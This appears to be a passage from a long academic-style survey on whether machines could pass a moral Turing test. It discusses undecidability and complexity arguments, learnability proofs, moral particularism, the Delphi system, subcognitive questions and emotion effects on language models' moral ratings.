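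A decidable problem can still be intractable. The usual evidence is a proof that the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which none is known. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* gives the example of choosing a rational action in a given situation, which has special cases that are NP-hard or worse.

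These results affect deciding, certifying, building and learning differently. The errand robot decides when it works out what to do with the extra thirty pounds. An inspector certifies the robot by proving that it will always behave acceptably. Engineers build the robot, perhaps by having a program learn the robot's rules from examples of human conduct. A limit on one of these tasks need not limit the others. Engineers constantly build software that nobody can certify, and people decide moral questions without proof that they will always decide acceptably.

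### Whether the machine will reach a decision

In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) applies the halting problem to machines that infer their moral principles from data about human conduct.

1. A moral agent must be able to reach a new decision in every situation, within the time available.
2. Nobody understands the principles that such a machine has inferred well enough to know how it will handle new situations.
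3. Because of the halting problem, no separate "Moral Checking Machine" can determine with certainty whether the machine will reach a decision or calculate for ever.
4. Such a machine is therefore not a moral agent and cannot replicate human moral reasoning.

Passamonti's example is a military drone on its way to destroy aircraft at an enemy base. It is committed to destroying military targets, minimising collateral damage and respecting international law. Shortly before the strike, it detects civilians near the target, apparently there as human shields. If its calculation about whether to abort never finishes, the drone carries on and hits the base without having decided to, whereas a human operator, according to Passamonti, would always decide.

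The third premise doesn't follow from the theorem, because the inspector has to check one drone, not every possible program. It also makes little difference that nobody understands the learned principles. A language model performs a fixed number of operations to produce each token, and its developers can cap the number of tokens in a reply. Anyone can then prove that the model will stop, even without knowing what it will output.

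Engineers can get the same guarantee for any program by adding a timer. If the drone hasn't finished its calculation after two seconds, it aborts. The first premise already requires a decision within the time available, so the checker can run the program for the permitted number of steps and see whether it finishes. Passamonti might object that a drone that aborts when time runs out has not made a moral decision. But a soldier who follows the rule "if in doubt, hold fire" is in a similar position, and the rule may be a good one.

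Human operators freeze, faint and put off decisions until it is too late, and nobody can prove that a given operator will decide in every situation. If moral agency required such a proof, people would not be moral agents either.

A machine can imitate people without reaching a verdict on every moral question. A person presented with a moral dilemma may say "I honestly don't know" and leave it there, and a machine that imitates people should do the same about as often as they do.

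### Certifying an arbitrary machine

A theorem that H. G. Rice published in 1953 extends the halting result to any property that depends only on which output a program gives for each input, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. No program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property. If being moral is such a property, no inspector could have a procedure that sorts all possible machines into moral and not moral.

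Alfonseca and colleagues used similar reasoning in 2021 to argue that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary intelligent machine is safely contained. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) replies that the conclusion doesn't follow for containment or for morality. One of his examples is a self-driving bus carrying twenty schoolchildren. A program that took an hour to find the right action would be useless, because the bus has less than a second to choose between going off a 400-metre bluff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car full of elderly people.

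Being moral therefore plausibly depends on speed as well as outputs, and Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties that depend on speed. Pointless loops can slow a program down without changing its outputs, so two programs with identical outputs could differ in whether they count as moral.

This reply leaves the matter open, because Fox only conjectures that moral machines must be reasonably fast, and he also proves that some properties not covered by Rice's theorem are undecidable. Settling the question would require a much more precise definition of "moral". If speed is a requirement, the inspector must also prove that the machine is fast enough.

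Even if no universal certifier can exist, engineers may be able to build a moral machine and prove things about that one machine. They can also test it, although a test gives evidence rather than proof. If a moral Turing test has a maximum length, whether a machine would pass is decidable in theory. An inspector who knew how likely people were to give each reply could run the machine through every possible conversation and compare the results, although this would take longer than the universe has existed.

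In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014), Englert, Siebert and Ziegler have the robot rather than the inspector face the undecidable problem. In their variant of the trolley problem, one of two choices is clearly better, but the robot cannot compute which, because that would require solving the halting problem. As an invented example, suppose a saboteur has installed a program that will cut off a hospital's power if it ever stops running. The robot must decide whether to move the patients, which would endanger some of them.

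No machine can get every case of this sort right, but people have no reliable method either. They would guess, or try to find the saboteur. A judge who asked about the hospital could identify the machine only if it seemed less unsure than a person would.

### Moral problems that take too long

Most moral problems that people face are decidable, but finding the exact answer may take far too long. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) finds tractability problems in most of the cases he examines from consequentialism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics. The possible actions combine in too many ways, their effects are uncertain, and other people's choices depend on one's own. Stenseke cites Shimony's 1994 proof that it is NP-hard to find the most probable explanation of the evidence in a belief network, a diagram of how events make each other more or less likely. Someone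 who must work out what probably happened before blaming anybody could face a problem of this form.

Suppose you are arranging your aunt's funeral and want to invite as many of her sixty relatives as you can without inviting any two who will quarrel. There are 2^60, or about 10^18, possible guest lists, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 36 years to check them all. With a hundred relatives, it would need about 40 trillion years. Cleverer methods would solve the problem quickly for most real families, but the general problem is NP-hard.

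When inviting relatives to a funeral, you would probably start with the closest, work outwards, and leave out anyone who would quarrel with somebody already invited, rather than check every possible guest list. For sixty relatives, this takes at most 60 × 59 ÷ 2 = 1,770 comparisons. The resulting list may be shorter than the best possible one, but you can finish it in time.

A machine that imitates people needs only this shortcut, including the mistakes it leads to. If it always found the best possible list, it would have solved a harder problem than it needed to and given the judge a clue that it was a machine.

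Cognitive scientists generally assume that all human thinking has to work within such limits. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* calls this the tractable cognition thesis and credits it to Frixione and van Rooij. According to the thesis, people have only the mental capacities they can exercise in a realistic time with limited resources. If it is true, human moral reactions are tractable, even though solving a moral theory's problems exactly may not be.

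### Learning from human behaviour

A program that runs quickly may still be very hard to find. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) argues that finding a human-like program by learning from human behaviour is intractable, even if human thinking is a form of computation and a program for it therefore exists.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect examples of situations paired with things people might do in them. Each situation s is a string of n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the smaller set that people might display in situation s. In a moral Turing test, s could be the conversation so far and B_s the replies a person might give. Dr Ingenia has to find a program A, no larger than K bits, for which

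Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε(n).

The first term on the right is the chance that a randomly chosen behaviour would be human-like. The second, ε(n), is the margin by which the program must beat chance. It may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed number d.

This is a very low bar. If 4 of 1,024 possible behaviours are human-like, random choice succeeds 0.39 per cent of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n² above chance, the program has to succeed 0.40 per cent of the time. Dr Ingenia needs only a non-negligible probability of finding such a program.

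Van Rooij and colleagues also generously assume that the data contain no errors, that Dr Ingenia may use any learning method anyone ever invents, and that a suitable program exists. If the task were intractable even under these assumptions, training a machine to pass a moral Turing test would look hopeless.

The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces random strings of bits, each labeled 0 or 1. Either some efficient program of at most k bits predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does more than negligibly better than tossing a coin. The task is to determine which is true, and Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable.

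Now suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows.

1. Give the method the labelled strings, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
2. Test the program it produces on fresh strings.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

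If a perfect program exists, the learning method should eventually find a program that beats chance; otherwise, there is none to find. The procedure would therefore give the right answer quickly and with high probability, which contradicts Hirahara's result. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no fast learning method exists.

They infer that present AI systems are only "decoys", which differ from people in an enormous number of situations and seem human because the tests are too lenient. They also reject the idea of learning one mental capacity at a time. If engineers could quickly learn and combine the parts, they could quickly learn the whole, which the theorem rules out.

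### Whether the proof is about people

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) finds a gap between the first step of the procedure and the original problem. Dr Ingenia's method was supposed to learn from human behaviour, but in the proof it receives strings from any source, provided that a computer can generate them in a reasonable time. A method could work well on human behaviour and fail on these strings. The procedure would then give wrong answers to Perfect-vs-Chance, and the proof would not reach its contradiction.

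Since the proof uses no facts about people, it would apply equally to other kinds of data. Guerzhoy's example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The same reasoning would show that learning to label them is intractable, although neural networks learned to do it in 2012. It would also show that no program could quickly learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones. The theorem does establish that no fast method can learn from every such source of data, but computer scientists already knew that some simple functions are very hard to learn from examples.

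Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that human behaviour is varied enough to contain the hard cases. They describe human intelligence as able to apply arbitrary beliefs to arbitrary new problems. A person with pen and paper can also, in principle, carry out any algorithm. For example, someone could encrypt messages by hand, and a program given only the messages and their encrypted versions might never find the method.

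Guerzhoy considers a defence of this kind and doubts that it works. People have small working memories, so they write down intermediate steps, and data that included those steps might be much easier to learn from. The data could be impossible to learn from without them, but only because someone had removed the useful part. The defence is even less promising for a moral test, because a judge would learn little about either party's morals by asking them to encrypt a paragraph.

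Learning methods also have inductive biases, built-in tendencies to find some patterns more easily than others. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet had a design that suits photographs and would not help with arbitrary strings. Some other design may suit human conversation, though Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that one does. A revised proof might still succeed if someone could define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that it is hard to learn.

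Language models' performance is evidence against applying the theorem to human text. These models predict the next word of unfamiliar writing far better than chance, even after thousands of words of context, while Dr Ingenia has to beat chance only slightly. Van Rooij and colleagues hold that success is possible only in trivially simple situations, and that the computational resources needed become astronomical as situations approach real human complexity. But the theorem establishes only how fast those requirements grow, not the point at which they become prohibitive, and the conversations in a moral Turing test have a fixed maximum length.

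The theorem also doesn't cover brain emulation, which doesn't involve learning from behaviour. The proof therefore doesn't rule out building a machine that passes the test, but this is no evidence that present training methods will produce one.

### Whether anyone can model a conversation

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that the obstacle lies in the mathematics a program would have to use. Computers can only run mathematical models, they argue, and nobody can obtain an adequate model of the complex system that human intelligence comes from, which is the human organism in its natural and social surroundings. They conclude that no computer can reproduce the behaviour this system generates, including dialogue, in which the context and the speakers' intentions keep shifting.

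The formal part of their argument concerns ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a counterexample from Peters, in which each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average across all players grows by 5 per cent a round, but the typical player loses about 5 per cent, because √(1.5 × 0.6) is about 0.949. If everyone starts with £100, the expected average after a hundred rounds is about £13,000, while the typical player has about 50 pence.

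Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour is also non-ergodic, so the conversations a model has after training will not follow the same distribution as its training data. Good results in training therefore do not guarantee good performance later.

But the absence of a guarantee doesn't imply failure. People also enter new conversations with brains shaped only by the past, and they usually cope. Non-ergodicity alone doesn't make a process hard to simulate either, since a few lines of code can simulate the gamble. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that real complex systems are not so simple. Their case depends on the premise that nobody can obtain an adequate model of human conversation, which is the point in dispute.

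They also respond to the argument from brain simulation. They say that nobody could obtain the equations and starting state for every particle in a brain and its environment, and that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one of the paths the brain might take. They don't claim that the brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if someone had this information. But an imitator probably doesn't need that much detail, and it can follow a single path, as any human contestant does.

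Recent general Turing tests count against the claim about dialogue. Neither Jones and Bergen's judges nor the Finnish judges could reliably identify a model that had been given a persona prompt.

Landgrebe and Smith's criticism of the evidence is mainly about benchmarks, standard sets of problems for comparing models. They cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. The auditors examined 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. They also found signs that some of the solutions had been in models' training data. A live judge who makes up new questions largely avoids both weaknesses.

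Another of their criticisms, based on Goodhart's law, applies better to Turing tests. The law is usually taken to mean that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A developer can write a persona prompt that exploits judges' outdated ideas about machines, and the machine will then fool more people without becoming much more like a person. GPTZero's success on transcripts that had fooled human judges suggests that something like this happened with GPT-4.5.

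The experiments are therefore good evidence that machines can convince ordinary people in conversation, but not that they could convince an expert. If Landgrebe and Smith are right, a skilled judge should always be able to expose a machine by raising situations unlike those in its training data, however much the models improve. A rigorous moral Turing test would check that prediction directly.

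## Whether moral judgement can be learned without a complete set of rules

Some moral philosophers expect a machine to fail in new situations for a different reason from Landgrebe and Smith's. They hold that moral judgement is not codifiable, meaning that no finite set of rules gives the right verdict in every case.

1. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
2. A computer can only follow rules.
3. A computer therefore cannot reproduce moral judgement.

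### Why a rulebook may never be complete

The usual source for the first premise is McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979), which takes the idea from Aristotle. One of McDowell's examples is a kind person, who pays attention to other people's feelings. Sometimes the fact that somebody will be upset is not what matters, because somebody else has a right, and a rule against upsetting people would then give the wrong answer. You could add an exception for rights, but the exception would need exceptions of its own. McDowell argues that however carefully you drafted the rules, cases would turn up in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong".

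Jonathan Dancy's moral particularism holds that moral thought doesn't depend on principles at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* bases this view on the claim that the same feature can count against one act and in favour of another. For example, an act's illegality is usually a reason not to do it, but if the law interferes with private life in a way that no law should, the illegality can be a reason to do it as a protest.

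Dancy's critics think some features always count the same way, for or against an act. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, gives the example of causing suffering to an animal or another non-rational being, which seems always to count against an act. But the first premise can still hold if a few features are like this. W. D. Ross, an earlier philosopher, thought that general principles do tell us what counts for or against an act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, he still saw no point in seeking exceptionless principles about what to do all things considered. If he was right, even a complete list of moral considerations would not give us a complete set of rules for deciding what to do.

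In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), a paper about weapons that choose their own targets, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser use these ideas to argue that a programmed machine could exercise moral judgement only if somebody could reduce it to a list of instructions, and that nobody can. They do not say what moral judgement does require. It might be consciousness or practical wisdom, but they think a programmed computer would lack it in either case. They present this as a limit on all future machines, not just current ones.

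Most of their effort goes into the first premise, which is at least plausible. The second is where the argument goes wrong.

### Two meanings of "rule"

McDowell and Dancy are talking about moral rules, such as "keep your promises". A computer has to follow rules for manipulating numbers, and a program can follow those exactly without containing any moral rules.

Even Dancy's reversal is easy to produce with arithmetic. Let L be 1 if an act breaks the law and 0 if it doesn't. Let U be 1 if the law in question is an unjust intrusion and 0 otherwise. A very small neural network, a program that multiplies numbers by adjustable weights and adds them up, could score the act as

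score = −L + 2 × max(0, L + U − 1).

Breaking an ordinary law scores −1, and breaking an intrusive one scores +1. If the act breaks no law, the score is 0.

Anyone can translate this formula back into a moral rule with one exception. But a large network may have billions of weights, and nobody chooses them by hand. Nobody has to know the moral rule, if there is one, to train the network. The designers supply examples with the desired answers, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the errors.

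An objector might reply that the finished network is itself a finite set of rules, so if it always gave the right verdict, morality would be codifiable. That is true in this very broad sense of "codifiable", but the first premise then becomes much harder to believe. It would have to mean that no finite description, however long and unreadable, could capture moral judgement. McDowell's examples don't support a claim that strong. He and Dancy are arguing about principles that a person could state and reason from.

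Marcello Guarini's *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010) calls a standard "surveyable" if it is short and simple enough for somebody to use as a premise in deciding what to do. A network may be able to learn moral judgement even if no complete set of surveyable standards captures it. A machine that imitates a human also only has to give the verdicts a human would give, even if they are wrong.

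### A network that learned from 59 cases

Guarini built an early example, the Moral Case Classifier, a neural network that reads a short case one phrase at a time. In each case, Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die, from one of six motives or with one of eight consequences. The phrases pass through a middle layer of 24 units, which also keeps a record of earlier phrases, and a single output unit then classifies the act as permissible or impermissible.

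Guarini trained one version of his network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. The training set included four cases of killing to escape an imposed burden, which he labelled impermissible, and four of letting somebody die to escape one, which he labelled permissible. The test set had 33 more cases of each kind, and the network classified all 66 in line with those labels, although he had not given it a rule about killing or burdens.

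Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how people learn right from wrong without principles. Guarini thinks his network is evidence against this. When he replaced the action with a blank, so that Jill did something unspecified to Jack and escaped a burden, the network output "permissible". When he entered only that Jill killed Jack, it output "impermissible". Guarini concludes that the network had in effect learned two general standards, one counting against killing and one counting in favour of escaping a burden, and had stored them in its weights.

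This dispute matters for particularism, but someone building an imitator doesn't have to settle it. If Dancy is right, the network learned without standards, and if Guarini is right, it learned standards that nobody had written into it. Either way, the second premise of the objection is false.

The experiment is very modest. Every test case recombined phrases from the training data, and a judge who asked about a piano, for example, would have used words outside the network's vocabulary.

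### Delphi

Delphi, a program from the Allen Institute for AI, accepts descriptions of almost any situation in ordinary English. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) built it from a language model with 11 billion weights, already trained on commonsense questions. They trained the model further on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. They call the collection a "moral textbook", though it contains verdicts on particular situations rather than a code of principles.

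Delphi could adjust its judgements to small changes in wording. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It classed throwing a ball as okay, throwing a metal ball as dangerous and throwing a meatball as rude. On Norm Bank examples not used in its training, its judgements were correct 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-3, which had not been trained on the Norm Bank.

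Delphi's failures were also easy to find. An article from the Carnegie Council reports that Delphi rated spending $15, $15,000 and $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as acceptable, and gave a negative judgement only at $15 billion. Visitors to the website soon got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements, and within days the site had a disclaimer. Nautilus found that Delphi rated becoming a robot as bad but becoming a cyborg as acceptable.

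Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* describes a weakness that Jiang and colleagues admitted. Delphi struggled with acts that might be illegal, such as running a red light in a hurry, which they say is never acceptable. Running one in an emergency, or stealing to feed hungry children, is harder to judge. A particularist would expect such cases to cause trouble, because how much the illegality matters depends on the other circumstances.

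An accuracy of 92.8 per cent would not be enough to stop a patient judge from identifying Delphi as a machine. Over 25 independent cases, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 1 − 0.928^25, or about 85 per cent. People also depart from the usual verdict, so one unusual answer would prove little, but few people would be indifferent to $15 million of presents. Delphi was also never meant to pass for a person, and its answers were only a few words long.

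The public sent Delphi more than four million queries, and the Allen Institute replaced it online with an improved version, Delphi+. Other researchers used Delphi to steer game-playing agents towards socially acceptable behaviour and to help detect unsafe dialogue. The study appeared in a journal as *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). By then, general-purpose language models could give a verdict and defend it at length, which a moral Turing test requires and Delphi could not do.

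### What happens on a new case

One could still object that a pattern learned from past cases may fail on new ones. Delphi was tested on unseen examples from the same collection as its training examples. A rigorous test would use cases that aren't drawn from any existing collection.

McDowell's paper can be used to make a strong version of this reply, although he doesn't discuss computers. He borrows an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which somebody taught to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008. The numbers up to 1000 fit both adding 2 and whatever this person was really doing. McDowell argues that most of us continue the same way after 1000 because we share a human nature and way of life, including a sense of which things are similar. A machine that lacks these might agree with people on a million old cases and then disagree on the next one.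 GPT-4o-mini did something like this in the rewording experiment, when it still condemned the man who only shaved the elder.

This is a good reason to insist on new cases, but it doesn't show that every machine must fail them. Children also learn from a few examples and a little explanation, which don't guarantee that they will judge new cases as their teachers would. McDowell points out that they usually do, and that this would be just as remarkable if we supposed they were following a hidden universal formula. So a learner can acquire moral judgement without a complete set of rules, because people do. We can find out whether a particular machine has done so by testing it. An emulated brain would also be a copy of a brain that already has the human sense of similarity.

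Dancy compares what an experienced moral judge knows to what a speaker knows about the word "and", which has no single core meaning. It is used differently in "two and two make four" than in "And what do you think you are doing?", said to a child out of bed at midnight. The comparison is encouraging for language models, perhaps more than he intended, because they have learned to use "and" well in new sentences without a definition that covers every use. But the comparison has limits, because ordinary text contains many examples of "and" and far fewer of unusual moral disputes. If models fail on strange moral cases, a shortage of examples is a more likely cause than the lack of a complete set of rules.

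### When people disagree with each other

A judge can recognise a bad answer to a new case only if people largely agree about it. McDowell describes hard cases in which both sides run out of arguments and can only say, "But don't you see?" If half the population would keep the piano and half would hand it over, neither verdict looks inhuman.

Suppose a judge sees only a yes or no from each party and knows how often people and the machine say yes. If those shares are p for people and q for the machine, the judge's best possible accuracy is

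½ + |p − q| ÷ 2.

| People who say yes | Machine says yes | Judge's best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | Never | 99% |
| 50% | Never | 75% |
| 50% | Half the time | 50% |

Testers can identify a machine by a strange verdict almost at once when people agree about a case, but much less reliably when people are divided. Testers could therefore try new cases on a sample of people first and include plenty on which nearly everyone gives the same answer. For example, hardly anybody thinks people should settle a dispute over a piano by burning it. Cases that divide people are still worth using, because people who disagree about the verdict may agree that some reasons for it are absurd.

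Disagreement also changes what the machine has to imitate. Suppose half of a town is strict about promises and would hand over the piano and repay a forgotten debt, while the other half would do neither. A machine that tosses a coin for each question matches the town's proportions on both. But half the time it is strict about one and lenient about the other, unlike anyone in the town, and a judge who knew this could identify it 75 per cent of the time. An imitator therefore has to learn which answers go together in one person and stay in character, as the lookup table with stored probabilities would. Delphi had a different aim and gave everybody the same verdict.

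Differences between cultures raise the same problem on a larger scale. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), by Awad and colleagues, collected about 40 million decisions from around the world on whom a driverless car should spare. The preference for sparing the young over the old was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries than elsewhere. A machine that learned only the world average would poorly imitate people in many places. If 90 per cent of one town and 30 per cent of an equally large town would hand over the piano, a machine that does so 60 per cent of the time matches the two towns combined. But a judge who knew the local figure could correctly tell the machine from a resident of either town 65 per cent of the time. Naming the population makes the test harder for the machine but gives it a definite target, even when people disagree about morality.

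### Whether ethics is an imitation game

In *A Lesson from AI: Ethics Is Not an Imitation Game* (2022), Génova and colleagues object to teaching machines morality by having them copy people. A machine that learns from the judgements of a prejudiced population can learn the prejudice too. Treating a minority fairly is right even if most people disagree, so a machine can't discover what is fair just by finding out what most people think.

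That is a sound objection to using a successful imitator as a moral adviser, but it is no reason to think that imitation will fail. If anything, the objection depends on imitation partly succeeding, since a machine can absorb people's prejudices only by learning something about how they judge. Jiang and colleagues accept much of the point. They cite John Rawls's view that ethics has to work "from both ends", with moral theory sometimes overruling widely held beliefs, and they describe Delphi as an attempt to work only from those beliefs.

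The objection does affect feasibility in one way. Some people reject the morals of their own community and argue for better ones, and a machine that only repeated majority opinion would imitate them badly. It would have to argue against what most of the community believes, but reformers have left a great deal of writing that it could learn from.

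## Whether imitation needs a body, feelings or consciousness

Some critics think a moral Turing test would expose a machine that had read everything people have written about right and wrong, because it would never have blushed, gone hungry or lost a friend. They may mean that it would fail for lack of a body, feelings or consciousness. These are three separate claims, and the evidence for each is different.

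### Questions about life in a body

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the cognitive scientist Robert French argued that only something that had experienced the world as people do could pass a Turing test. Over a lifetime, people build up a vast network of mostly unconscious associations. French calls a question "subcognitive" if the answer reveals part of this network. For example, an interrogator might ask how good "Flugly" is, from 0 to 10, as a child's name for a teddy bear or as the surname of a glamorous film star. Nobody can look the word up, but it sounds like "snugly" and "cuddly" and recalls the Ugly Duckling, so French expects most people to think it suits the bear and not the star.

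French's interrogator puts 50 to 100 such questions to a sample of people before the test. She then asks both contestants the same questions and picks the one whose answers are closer to the sample's average as the human. French thought testers could not ban subcognitive questions, because ordinary questions draw on the same associations. Even a person with eyes on their knees would have different associations with crawling, bicycles and long trousers, and a judge could detect the difference.

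A moral Turing test might ask how unkind it would be, on a scale where 10 is the most unkind, to laugh at a friend's small humiliations. The answers depend partly on knowing how it feels when your face goes hot with embarrassment.

| The friend | Sample's average | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waves back at someone who was waving to somebody else | 1.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Calls a teacher "Mum" | 2.5 | 4 | 2 |
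| Splits their trousers at a wedding | 3.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Has a card declined with a queue behind them | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Cries after losing a job | 9 | 8 | 9 |

The human's answer to a typical question is 1.5 points from the sample's average and the machine's is only 0.5, so the interrogator would pick the machine as the human. French's scoring rule favours a machine that has learned the average, so his argument depends on the claim that a machine without a body can't learn it.

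*Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (Turney, 2001) challenged that claim by using a search engine that covered about 350 million web pages to count how often words appeared near each other. To rate "Flugly" as a name, Turney searched for words beginning with "Flu" near "bear" on pages that mentioned "teddy", and near "actress" on pages that mentioned "glamorous". The name scored 10 for the bear, 2 for an accountant in a comedy film and 1 for the actress, the order French expected. As musical instruments, coconut shells scored higher than radios, and radios scored higher than banana peels.

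The experiment was fairly crude. In both sets of questions, the scale automatically gave one item a 10 and another a 1, so only the order of the scores is meaningful. A random order of three items would be right one time in six. The actress's score came from a single page about a milk advertising campaign, where "actress" appeared near "Fluid". Turney used only an informal survey to check whether the answers were human-like. But the experiment shows how a machine could learn bodily associations from text, because people write a great deal about teddy bears, smells and falling over. Language models now learn from far more text with far better methods.

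French later took this possibility seriously in *Dusting Off the Turing Test* (2012). He imagined a machine with a record of everything a person had ever seen, heard, said and read, and similar records for perhaps millions of other people. He suggested that the machine might use these records to build a web of associations enough like a person's to pass. Researchers had already recorded about 85 per cent of one child's waking life up to the age of three.

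Later that year, however, French was still convinced that no machine would pass in the foreseeable future. In *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (2012), he argued that judges could always find another odd fact about having a body. For example, if you press your palms together with your middle fingers folded down so that the knuckles touch, you can't separate your ring fingers. A machine could learn this fact by reading French's article, so a judge would need a new one each time.

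Few facts about the body have anything to do with morality. A question about the body is useful in a moral test only if bodily experience affects the moral reaction. Suppose a climber freezes in fear on a ledge and leaves a partner stuck below. How much you blame the climber may depend on whether you have ever been that frightened.

*Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?* (Segersven and Arminen, 2025) describes a rock-climbing test in which the model couldn't talk convincingly about fear, so that model might well struggle with such a case.

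This failure doesn't show that the model needed a body. Someone who had a body and had felt fear, but had never climbed, would probably also struggle to pass as a climber. Segersven and Henttonen mention earlier research in which even second-generation Finnish Somalis, who had grown up in Finland, had difficulty passing as majority Finns. It would be useful to compare the model with a non-climber who had read a lot about climbing. If the non-climber did much better, that would be evidence that general bodily experience helps.

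The newer Finnish experiment with ChatGPT 5.2 found no sign of this weakness. The judges relied on evidence of a body or physical surroundings in 14 exchanges, and they were right as often as wrong. But 14 exchanges are too few to show that the weakness has gone.

French also accepted that somebody could in theory build a machine that fell off bicycles, smelled sewage and tasted strawberries, though he assumed that nobody would do so soon. An emulated brain might not need a new body, because it would start with memories of living in one. So even if French was right about computers that had only read about human life, another kind of machine could still pass in principle.

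### Whether moral judgement needs emotion

Many psychologists think that moral judgement depends heavily on emotion. In 2001, Jonathan Haidt argued that people mostly reach moral verdicts through quick, emotional intuitions and find reasons for them afterwards. Joshua Greene thinks that an emotional process competes with a deliberative one. On Greene's account, people object to pushing the bystander off the bridge largely because the thought of it provokes a strong emotional reaction.

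If these theories are right, a machine without emotions can't reach moral verdicts the way people do, but it might reach the same verdicts in another way. Someone who felt nothing about the bridge case could still learn that most people are horrified by it and answer as they would.

People with psychopathy provide a natural test because they have unusually little empathy or guilt. Psychologists have examined whether they can tell moral wrongs from conventional ones. Hitting a classmate is a moral wrong, while talking during a lesson breaks a convention. Most people say hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, but talking would be fine.

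James Blair gave this task to ten offenders with psychopathy and ten without it in *A cognitive developmental approach to morality* (1995). Only the offenders without psychopathy drew the usual distinction. Those with psychopathy treated breaches of convention as moral wrongs, saying that these acts would be wrong even with permission. Blair had predicted that they would treat moral wrongs as breaches of convention. They also mentioned the victim's welfare less often when explaining their answers. Blair suggested that they may have condemned everything to seem reformed, in which case their answers are weak evidence of what they knew.

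Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl tried to remove that incentive in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* (2012). They told 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy that eight of sixteen acts would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked the prisoners to identify those eight, so condemning all sixteen was no longer an option. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict their accuracy, but IQ and some components of the psychopathy score did.

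A study of 109 people has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of about .27 and could easily miss a smaller one. But the result undermines the claim that people with little empathy can't know which acts others regard as moral wrongs.

This gives some support to the idea that imitation is possible without feeling, but people with psychopathy have some emotions and have spent their lives among other people. Sorting sixteen acts is also much easier than answering a judge's questions for an hour. If Blair's finding about victims holds up, a judge might learn more from someone's reasons than from their verdicts. Language models are unlikely to leave victims out of their reasons, since GPT-4 mentioned the victim's rights when explaining why robbery was wrong.

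### When the wording is emotional

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, tested whether emotional language changes models' moral judgements. They took 4,678 situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They had GPT-5.1 write two new versions of each, one with a positive emotion and one with a negative emotion, while keeping the action the same. For example, a line about buying a purebred puppy instead of adopting from a shelter began with "Feeling joy" in one version and "Feeling remorse" in the other. Seven models then rated every version from 1 (a clear moral violation) to 7 (entirely acceptable or praiseworthy).

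The table shows the average change from the original rating for four of the models, and the results for four people who rated 100 of the situations.

| Rater | Positive emotion | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Four people | +0.20 | +0.25 |

The shift of 1.21 points came from Qwen-3-8B, a small model, and the ratings of the strongest models barely changed. Although remorse is a negative emotion, it tended to raise the ratings, perhaps because people who write about remorse often go on to forgive.

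These shifts don't show that the models felt anything. The emotion belongs to the narrator, and the rater only reads about it. A program that learned to associate "joy" with approval and "disgust" with disapproval would respond similarly. Qwen-3-8B's ratings shifted more than the four people's, so if the size of the shift measured feeling, the model would have stronger feelings than they do. A test of whether feelings affect judgement has to change the mood of the person judging. In a 2006 experiment that Saim and Jiang cite, Valdesolo and DeSteno did this and found that a good mood made people less rigid about moral rules.

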